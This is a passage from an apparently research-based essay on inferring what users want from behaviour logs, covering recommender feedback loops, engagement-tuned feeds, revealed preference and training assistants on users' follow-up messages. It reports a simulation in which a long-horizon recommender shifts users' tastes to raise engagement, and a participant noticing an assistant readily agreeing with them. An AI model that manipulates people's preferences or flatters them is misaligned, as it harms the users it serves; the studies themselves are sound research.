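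Amazon could measure this by switching recommendations off for some shoppers. The researchers couldn't, so they looked for a natural experiment, an event that happens to separate causes as a designed experiment would. They searched for days when visits to one product suddenly rose to at least five times their usual level, while the number of people who reached the recommended products directly, such as by searching, stayed fairly steady. They required steady direct visits because a television interview with a novelist could raise interest in all of the novelist's books at once. If direct visits to a recommended product hold steady, demand for it probably hasn't changed, and any extra clicks on the recommendation are from people who wouldn't otherwise have looked for it.

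Here is how the calculation works, with invented numbers.

| | Ordinary day | Day of the jump | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the gloves page | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| Clicks from there to the hat | 12 | 27 | 15 |
| Direct visits to the hat | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The 500 extra visitors made 15 extra clicks, so the recommendation causes 3 clicks per 100 visitors. On an ordinary day, 100 visitors make 12 clicks, and the recommendation causes 3 of them. The other 9 come from people who would have found the hat anyway and used the recommendation as a shortcut.

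The real data covered more than 4,000 jumps and gave similar results, with a rate of about 3%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that at least 75% of the clicks on these recommendations would probably have happened without them.

The estimate depends on the extra visitors being as open to recommendations as ordinary visitors. If they came only to glance at a product in the news, they would click less, and the estimate of the recommendations' effect would be too low. In fact, they were somewhat more likely than ordinary visitors to be people who often looked at that kind of product. Ebooks and popular products were overrepresented, and the study covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list.

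Of all visits, 30% came through recommendations, and a quarter of those is about 8% of the total. A randomised trial cited by Sharma and colleagues provides a rough check. Among 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, recommendations raised page views per person by 5% to 9%. The 8% falls within that range, which is encouraging, although the two shops may not be alike.

This is encouraging for analysts because most of the clicks reflected an interest the shopper already had. The remaining clicks can reflect real interest too, since a shopper may be glad to discover a hat. But those clicks depended on what Amazon chose to show, and different recommendations would have left a different record of the same person. The log also doesn't distinguish those clicks from the rest.

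### Learning from its own recommendations

A recommender trained on these clicks learns partly from the effects of its own earlier choices. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. It works as follows:

1. The system ranks items for each user according to its current guess about their tastes.
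2. Each user picks one item. The simulation multiplies how much they expect to like each item by its rank to the power of −0.8, and they take the highest result.
3. The system records the pick as evidence of the user's taste.
4. It retrains on all the picks so far and produces new rankings.

Under the rule in step 2, an item in second place counts for 0.57 of its value. Suppose the first item is worth 0.5 to a user and the second is worth 0.8. The second item scores 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46, so the user picks the first. The system then records the worse item as the user's preference and becomes more likely to recommend similar items to this user and to users it classifies as similar.

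Chaney and colleagues compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. When a system trained only once, its users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained after every round, users kept becoming more alike, with no matching gain in how much they liked their picks. This happened with every system except one that recommended at random. Users who benefited least from their recommendations tended to converge the most.

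An analyst who had only the final log might conclude that these users had similar tastes. But the simulated tastes were fixed, so the simulation shows that behaviour can converge without any change in what people like. It can't show how large the analyst's error would be on real platforms, where people also get bored or hear about things from friends. In preliminary tests, weighting methods reduced the convergence and left users better off. These methods are related to those search engines use to correct clicks for position.

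The loop also makes it harder to test a replacement. If engineers judge a new recommender by how well it predicts old clicks, they will favour one that resembles the system that helped produce those clicks.

### People who try to train the algorithm

Users also know that platforms record what they do. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. After a warm-up, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information. Everyone actually heard songs chosen at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed about the algorithm.

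People who thought likes counted gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes in five minutes, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time counted. If a music service announced that it would count listening time instead of likes, its log could show a sharp fall in likes without any change in musical taste.

The researchers also told a random half of the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to train the algorithm faster.

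Part of the difference between 11.7 and 6.4 could be obedience, since people who hear that likes matter may feel they should use them. Obedience is a less likely explanation for the effect of promising recommendations, because people who were promised them also used the pause and rewind controls more, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. However, the information about likes and listening time changed behaviour about as much among people who weren't expecting recommendations as among those who were. If people were only trying to improve their own recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on those expecting them.

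In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want to see too much of it later. Others browsed privately or kept separate accounts for different moods. When people do this, a skipped song may be one they enjoy, and a single account may record only some of their interests.

### Systems that change what people want

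A platform might change people's tastes as well as their behaviour. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that aims to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to move people towards the easier ones.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, who gradually adopted whatever tastes were convenient given what they expected the system to offer. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which aimed only to make the next choice engaging, with one that planned ahead. They also trained a version that planned ahead but lost points for recommendations that would have poorly suited users' "natural" tastes, meaning those they developed when recommendations were random.

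| How well the chosen items suited | Short-sighted | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead did best when judged by the tastes people had at the time, which guided their clicks. But judged by their original tastes, its recommendations were slightly worse than no recommendations. A company that looked only at engagement would choose this system, and the company's log would contain satisfied users whose tastes the system had changed.

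Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that changing people's tastes would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that not every real platform works this way. The simulation is therefore evidence that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. A change of taste also isn't necessarily bad. Someone who learns to enjoy jazz through a music service may be grateful for the change.

In a log, this case can look the same as the one that Chaney and colleagues simulated, because in both a person clicks on more and more of the same kind of thing. In one case the person has come to prefer it, and in the other the system simply puts it first.

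### What experiments can settle

Companies can reply that randomised tests let them measure how much influence they have. Users are randomly assigned different versions of a product, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the versions. The experiment that hid Google's AI Overviews from some users and the trial on the Latin American shopping site both worked this way.

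Experiments that compare two versions of a product can't show what people would do without either. Suppose 30% of a shop's visitors look at running shoes when it recommends them, and 20% do when it doesn't. The recommendation raises the share by 10 percentage points, but the 20% isn't a natural level of demand, because those visitors still saw the shop's search results, photographs and prices.

Carroll and colleagues describe their random recommendations as an approximation to having no recommender. These recommendations have the same limitation, because a random selection still depends on what the platform stocks. If 70% of a music service's songs are pop, a listener with random recommendations will hear mostly pop.

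People also bring habits from other services. In the music experiment, participants who knew nothing about the algorithm gave more likes than those who thought that listening time counted. Cen and colleagues suggest that the first group had learned from services such as Spotify that likes matter. Similarly, someone in a test without search suggestions may have spent years learning to write short queries.

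Short tests can miss feedback loops as well. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, training the system once had a mild effect that faded, but the effect grew when the system was retrained repeatedly. If both versions in a test learn from everyone's clicks, each is partly influenced by the other, so the measured difference may be too small.

For many decisions, a company only needs to compare two versions of its product. It can decide whether to keep a suggestion without knowing what people would have typed without it. A developer who wants to learn people's goals needs more, and could start by comparing very different products. If people ask about racing on a sore knee in a search box, in a chat window and aloud to a phone, the question probably didn't come from any one design. Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms at least record which recommender was running when each action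 happened, so that analysts can try to separate its influence later.

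## Whether goals can be recovered from behaviour

Even a perfect experiment on a platform shows only what people do. To infer what they want, analysts usually rely on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people choose what they like best, so their choices show what they like. This argument has five premises when applied to a log.

1. The person chose from options they had noticed.
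2. They understood those options.
3. The choice served a stable goal.
4. They would endorse that goal on reflection.
5. With enough data, an analyst can separate the person's goals from their mistakes.

If all five assumptions are true, analysts can recover the person's goals from a large enough log. The first three are often false, but analysts have reasonable ways to cope with that. The last two are much harder to defend.

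### What the person saw, believed and wanted

People often don't notice all their options. The usual reply is that analysts can estimate which ones people saw, as search engines do when they correct for position bias.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this reply to many other kinds of behaviour. It treats each action as a choice from a set of options, which the analyst has to reconstruct if nobody listed them. When someone switches off a robot, for example, the alternative was to let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person disliked what it was about to do.

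The same reasoning applies to words. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay still. Similarly, a person who types "knee pain running" could have typed only "knee pain", so running probably matters to them. The inference is weaker if they accepted a suggestion from the search box, because they weren't choosing from every possible query. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who gets the options wrong may infer the wrong goal.

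People also misunderstand their options. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and confidently emailed colleagues about it. A colleague then explained that the policy no longer existed. A log that ended with the email would suggest that ChatGPT's answer was what this person needed.

A mistaken choice can still reveal a goal if the analyst knows what the person believed. For example, an email containing an error makes sense as an attempt to give colleagues correct information if the sender thought it was accurate. But logs record neither beliefs nor goals, and an analyst can often explain the same action by assuming a different belief or a different goal. Someone who clicks "Cure knee pain in three minutes" may believe the title, or may be a journalist collecting false claims. What they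 do next can help tell these apart, since a believer is more likely to leave quickly in disappointment.

Finally, a choice may not reflect a stable goal. The person may be exploring, or something irrelevant may have influenced them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. If a shop used those prices to estimate how much people like wine, its estimates would partly reflect those digits.

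One reply is that a goal doesn't have to last long to be worth serving. The runner will stop caring about Sunday's race on Monday, but a search engine that helped on Friday still served something the runner wanted. A weaker reply is that outside influences average out over many choices. That is plausible when the influences vary, as social security numbers do, but not when a platform's design pushes everyone the same way every day, because more data then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing.

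### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Someone can notice and understand their options, make the same choice every evening and still wish they hadn't. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume they wanted more.

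Their model applies this to a feed of posts or videos. The person has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which cares about how the whole visit turns out. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how long the impulsive self will stay.

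The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the person could do with that time instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W in lost time. So, as long as the person opens the app,

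average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The table compares four versions of a feed.

| Feed | p | q | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
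| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 0 (never opens the app) | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the average session from five items to eight. One cuts the person's benefit from 5 to 2, and the other raises it from 5 to 8. A company that sees only average session lengths can't tell which change happened, even if it wants to make its users happy.

If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions grow to ten items, at which point the person's net benefit is zero. If sessions grew any longer, opening the app would leave the person worse off, so they would quit. When only moreishness changes, the most engaging version of the feed therefore gives the person no net benefit. Someone reading the log would see a user who seemed very keen until they suddenly stopped opening the app.

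Greater engagement does not always make people worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for a person than other content on offer, it must create a stronger impulse to keep going, or hold their reflective interest for longer but give less value per item, or both. For example, a long series of instructional videos can hold that interest for longer but give less value per video when one short video would have been enough.

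Moreish content can be good for people if it is also more enjoyable. If p rises from 0 to 0.5 in the original feed and v rises from 2 to 2.5, the person stays for one item too many, but their net benefit rises from 5 to 1.5 × 5 − 1 = 6.5. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and every item is worth about the same, the most engaging content is close to the best for its users. This is the strongest defence of reading engagement as endorsement, but it only works for platforms whose content isn't very moreish, and the model can't be used to identify them.

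Another assumption of the model is that what people want on reflection is what they really want. Most people would probably agree in the case of the chips. But someone who plans to spend the evening reading philosophy and happily watches football instead might decide the plan was a mistake.

People may mind the unwanted part of a session more than its total length. For *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them after 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When the researchers considered both together, the effect of length halved. This fits the model, but the surveys came after the sessions, and someone who regrets an hour of scrolling may wrongly remember planning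 to stop after ten minutes.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether a feed ranked by engagement shows people what they say they want. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted actions, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, which show what people would have seen based only on whom they had chosen to follow.

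Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If it was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the other side. The table shows how the tweets picked by the algorithm differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of the recent tweets varied. All the differences are statistically significant.

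| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author's anger (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author's anger (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the service when tweets were ranked by engagement than when they appeared in order of time. But when asked, people only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the most recent ones. The extra time they spent therefore didn't show a clear preference for what the algorithm chose.

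The researchers also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and took the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with the engagement-ranked feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides.

Ranking tweets by stated preference reduced hostility, but almost all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the feed contained fewer tweets from that side. This ranking could therefore make feeds calmer but more one-sided. That doesn't show that people's answers were wrong, since many may want a one-sided feed even after thinking about it. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without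 making the feed more one-sided.

Nobody used the simulated feed, and it could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A real platform could find civil tweets from the other side outside this small pool. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and rating 20 tweets one after another may have tired them.

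A newer study suggests that some actions are better evidence of people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) about values such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against those values (−0.15). In a replication, the algorithm's choices still went against Democrats' values but slightly matched Republicans'.

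People's likes and reposts also correlated with their values, at 0.22 to 0.41 depending on the action and the party. Replies hardly did, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Yet X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts like those.

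If so, this problem differs from the one in the chips example. Someone who argues with a post may endorse doing so, and the mistake is to treat the argument as a request for more posts like it. An analyst could partly fix this by relying more on follows and likes than on replies. But the explanation is tentative, because the data on individual engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and fewer than 7% of engagements were replies.

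### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even being able to predict what a person would do in every possible situation wouldn't reveal the person's goals.

They describe behaviour as the product of two things. The reward function, R, gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the resulting behaviour:

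behaviour = planner(R)

Suppose the runner with the sore knee decides to race on Sunday. The next table gives three explanations.

| Explanation | Value of racing | Value of resting | How the runner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Races, whatever the values are |

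All three explanations predict that the runner will race. The same construction works for every other choice the runner could make, because reversing both the runner's values and the way the runner chooses leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as two minus signs cancel out. So no further observation of the runner's behaviour can rule out the anti-rational explanation. An assistant that accepted this explanation would try to give the runner the opposite of what they want.

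Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the anti-rational explanation, which is about as simple as the rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for the rational runner needs only a few extra instructions to reverse the signs and produce the anti-rational explanation.

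Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead to the wrong one. People have goals but also make mistakes, so a correct account would have to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is simpler to assume that people want to do exactly what they do, since this requires little more than a description of their behaviour. But that would imply that the runner wanted to open a clinic's booking page and leave 20 seconds later.

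The proof that R and −R can produce the same behaviour is straightforward, but other parts of the argument are less certain. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages. They also conjecture that the correct explanation is complex, citing evidence such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational.

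"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an analyst has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observing behaviour can't supply these. People clearly have such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Nobody seriously believes that the runner hates racing and always picks what they hate. A defender of learning from behaviour can therefore reply that a modest assumption is enough in practice: the more someone wants an option, the more likely they are to choose it. Jeon and colleagues express this with a standard formula, known as Boltzmann rationality:

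P(choice) = exp(β × r(choice)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all options

Here r is how much the person wants an option, and β is how reliably they choose what they want. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is very large, they almost always choose the option they want most.

Suppose someone offered a running video and a cooking video picks the running video 73% of the time. For two options, the formula implies that

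β × (value of running − value of cooking) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

If β is 1, the running video is worth 1 more to this person than the other video. If β is 2, it is worth 0.5 more. If β is −1, the person is anti-rational and the running video is worth 1 less. All three values of β fit the data equally well. Assuming that β is positive rules out −1. Under both remaining values the person prefers the running video, though by different amounts, and a recommender that only has to pick one of the two videos doesn't need the amount.

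Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula can describe many kinds of evidence, including demonstrations, corrections, instructions and the state of a room. Shoes lined up by the door, for example, suggest that someone wants them there. An algorithm can combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent once the goal is fixed.

Psychologists and economists have long used the formula to model human choices, and Jeon and colleagues derive it mathematically. If an analyst knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the formula assumes as little else as possible about which choices they will make. But the analyst can't work out that shortfall from the choices without knowing what the person wanted. Researchers can measure it in experiments where they set the goal, as in the tests of information foraging, but an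 analyst who applies the result to a log is assuming that people make similar mistakes outside the experiment.

The formula works best when mistakes are random. If a person wants to watch five videos each evening but always watches eight, the formula would imply that they want eight, and a year of data would only make the analyst more confident in that wrong answer. Adding an impulsive self to the model could give the right answer, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person who watches eight may also have wanted all eight. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong model of people may infer worse goals than a designer could have written by hand.

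Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that analysts need assumptions to infer goals from behaviour, but it doesn't show that good assumptions are hard to find. It is probably safe to assume that someone looking up an exchange rate wants the page they keep choosing. That assumption is much less safe for someone using a feed that a company has tuned to keep people watching, because the tuning can make users' mistakes systematic.

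### Asking people

An analyst can also ask people what they wanted. If the person who watches eight videos says they wanted five, then p/(1 − p) = 3, so p is 0.75 and the feed is too moreish. Because companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys this way, to find out when engagement is a good guide to what people want. Some companies already combine surveys with engagement data. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer questions about individual posts, and that using these predictions in rankings can keep more people coming back.

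Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to asking people what they want, because an answer is also behaviour. An anti-rational person could say the opposite of what they want. Answers help only if the analyst assumes that people usually know what they want and try to say so, which is reasonable but not always true.

Survey results depend on who replies, and people's answers can also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news topics that 698 people said interested them with the topics they read. The topic each person read most was on their list 77% of the time, but it was still on the list 62% of the time when the lists were randomly shuffled between people. The lists also overlapped little with the full range of topics people read most, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People seem to know their main interests but not everything they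 will want to read about as events happen.

People may also give answers that make them look good. In Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young adults said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To help them answer honestly, the researchers asked them to design a feed for a fictional person. Their feeds were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. But people may pick higher-quality news for someone else than they would read themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because it left out people who didn't have one.

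Another approach is to let people make requests whenever they like. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Threads, a social network owned by Meta, that accepts requests such as "more NBA news" or "less politics". A language model turns each request into rules for choosing posts, which the service applies to the person's feed. This lets people state their considered preferences even when their clicks suggest otherwise. If someone asks for less politics and then opens every political post, the service at least has a record of both the request and the clicks.

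An automated judge checks whether posts fit the request. Of 89 posts it passed as relevant, people also labelled 84 (94%) as relevant. However, pairs of human raters initially agreed only 68% of the time, and the judge's strict standard excluded more than half of the posts that people considered relevant.

In the week after making a request, people used Threads 4% to 9% more than in the week before. The study had no comparison group, so people may have made requests because they were already becoming more interested in Threads. The researchers also counted each hour with any activity as a session, so one long evening of scrolling counts as several. They acknowledge that usage doesn't measure whether people got what they asked for, and propose a randomised test that would.

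People can give better answers about a conversation with an AI assistant once they know how things turned out. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation when it ends, and again when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation. The second time, it also shows them the original conversation and a summary of what they did in between. Participants said their browsing history helped them remember how they had reached a decision.

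Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their rated trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. Some had tried the advice, and others had checked it against another source. The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but trust was one of five ratings the researchers tested. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 20% of the time. The surveys may also have changed people's opinions. One participant said that answering them repeatedly had made them notice how readily the assistant agreed with them, which made them more critical of its answers.

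## Follow-up messages as evidence of what users wanted

People often judge an assistant's answer without being asked. Suppose the runner with the sore knee asks an assistant for exercises, gets a six-week programme, and replies, "That's too slow, my race is on Sunday." The chat log now contains a complaint about the answer and the deadline, which the search log lacked. Developers collect replies like this to train models, but they can't get this feedback from chats that end without such a reply.

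### Longer requests

People also tend to put more into their first message to an assistant than into a search box. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied two research tools on the Asta platform. PaperFinder returns a list of papers with short summaries. ScholarQA writes a report with citations, in sections that the reader opens one at a time. The dataset covers February to August 2025 and contains 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and similar actions from users who had opted in. The researchers compared a sample of these queries with queries to Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine.

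| | PaperFinder | ScholarQA | Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 17.0 | 37.0 | 5.4 |
| Average number of stated constraints | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

A constraint is a condition such as a date range or a research method. Some people pasted whole paragraphs of a draft before asking their question, and these long queries raise the averages. Short keyword strings were still the most common style on both tools, even among experienced users. People may take their harder questions to Asta and their simple ones to Semantic Scholar, so the tool itself may account for only part of the difference.

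The clicks show that people read these reports differently from a list of search results. ScholarQA's readers skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in more than half of the reports. They opened the second section most often and later sections less, much as people neglect lower search results. Half of ScholarQA's users went back to an old report, typically hours later.

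Fewer than 2% of reports received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Haddad and colleagues measured success by clicks on papers. People who clicked were more likely to come back, which supports this choice. But the click rate fell by 24% between a PaperFinder user's first and fourth queries. The researchers think experienced users get what they need from the summaries. If so, the measure counts some successes as failures, as search companies did when they counted every abandoned search as a failure.

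ScholarQA didn't accept follow-up messages at the time, so 19% of its users submitted a nearly identical query, often adding a format or a language. Others typed their requests into the feedback form. One wrote, "Its very good but I need to add a historical component". This user praised the answer but also added a requirement, so it isn't obvious whether a developer should record the comment as approval.

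### Turning replies into labels

Developers usually have a language model label each follow-up message as satisfied, dissatisfied or unclear. They attach the label to the assistant's previous answer, discard the unclear cases and train on the rest.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 108 conversations by hand to find out when users give feedback. The conversations came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, gathered on a site where people test and compare models, and WildChat, gathered from a free chat service whose users agreed to share their logs. The researchers counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for information the answer had left out.

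By this definition, 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS contained feedback, as did 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, nearly all messages did. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS figure is probably too high for ordinary chats, because those conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, got a very different result from WildChat. A language model classified 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as expressing no clear view. The two studies used different samples, but they also defined feedback differently. Suppose the runner asks, "What if it only hurts going downstairs?" Liu and colleagues would count this as negative feedback if the first answer should have covered stairs. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question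 as mild approval, because it suggests that the user is engaged. Either interpretation could be right for a particular runner, but the researchers could not ask the users.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which users themselves had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. The researchers tested whether software could identify these messages, using a measure on which guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect method scores 100%. The best methods scored about 33%. The dataset is small, but the result suggests that many dissatisfied users don't show it in their next message.

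Context helped the software interpret some messages but led it to misinterpret others. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". The software could recognise this as a complaint more easily when it also had the user's previous message. Another user received advice about a search function and replied by pasting in a line of code. GPT-5.1 wrongly treated the change of subject as a sign of dissatisfaction.

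A model that rates an answer without seeing the user's reply doesn't do well either. In Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, general-purpose AI judges scored 6,474 answers that 90 users had rated, and the correlation with the users' ratings was at most 0.21. It rose to 0.36 when the judge also had a summary of how the same person had rated earlier answers. This suggests that satisfaction depends a good deal on the person as well as the answer.

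One option is to use only replies that clearly judge the result. Under the labelling instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), the labeller checks for this first, and sarcasm, silence, moving on, and thanks for the effort count as unclear. This should produce fewer wrong labels, but it leaves the developer with feedback mainly from people who speak bluntly.

### Training on approval and on complaints

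For WildReward, Peng and colleagues turned WildChat replies into about 186,000 training examples. They gave an answer 1 point if the user rejected it, 2 if the user corrected an error, 3 if the user showed positive engagement, such as by asking a relevant follow-up question, and 4 if the user was plainly satisfied. They left out unclear cases, except for about 12,000 they counted as positive because each was close to a positive reply on a similar subject.

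They then trained a reward model, which scores new answers, to estimate the probability that an answer's label y is higher than 1, 2 and 3. The score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 2.7, the average label they imply. The researchers used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Its average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, or to 60.4 with a reward model trained on conventional comparisons between answers. For a fixed amount of data, reward models trained on replies from more users did better.

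Some users complain when an assistant properly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for these complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. The next table shows how often the smaller of their two reward models preferred the right answer with and without these corrections.

| Kind of request | With corrected labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, so the model should refuse | 90.4% | 28.5% |
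| Harmless, so the model should help | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The correction made the reward model worse at preferring helpful answers when a request was harmless. But without it, the reward model learned from a few hundred annoyed users that refusing is almost always bad. So a reward signal based on replies can depend heavily on a very small group of people.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, rely on complaints instead of approval. In their data, which also comes from WildChat, users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. For each answer that drew a complaint, the model being trained reads the complaint and an instruction to improve, then writes a new answer. Training makes the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

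DRIFT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, from 55.1 to as much as 58.4. A rival method that used praised answers as good examples and the model's own answers as bad ones lowered the score to 44.0 after two rounds. The methods also differ in their good examples, which change as the model improves in DRIFT but stay fixed in the rival, so these results don't show that praise is useless. DRIFT also assumes that the new answer is better than the old one, without checking with the user who complained.

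### Why complaints helped on one test and not another

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used complaints to produce training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old requests, then trained two weaker models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those answers. In one version they gave GPT-4o-mini only the request, and in another they added the original answer and the user's complaint. The table shows the results for WildChat on two benchmarks, where higher scores are better. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests.

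| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
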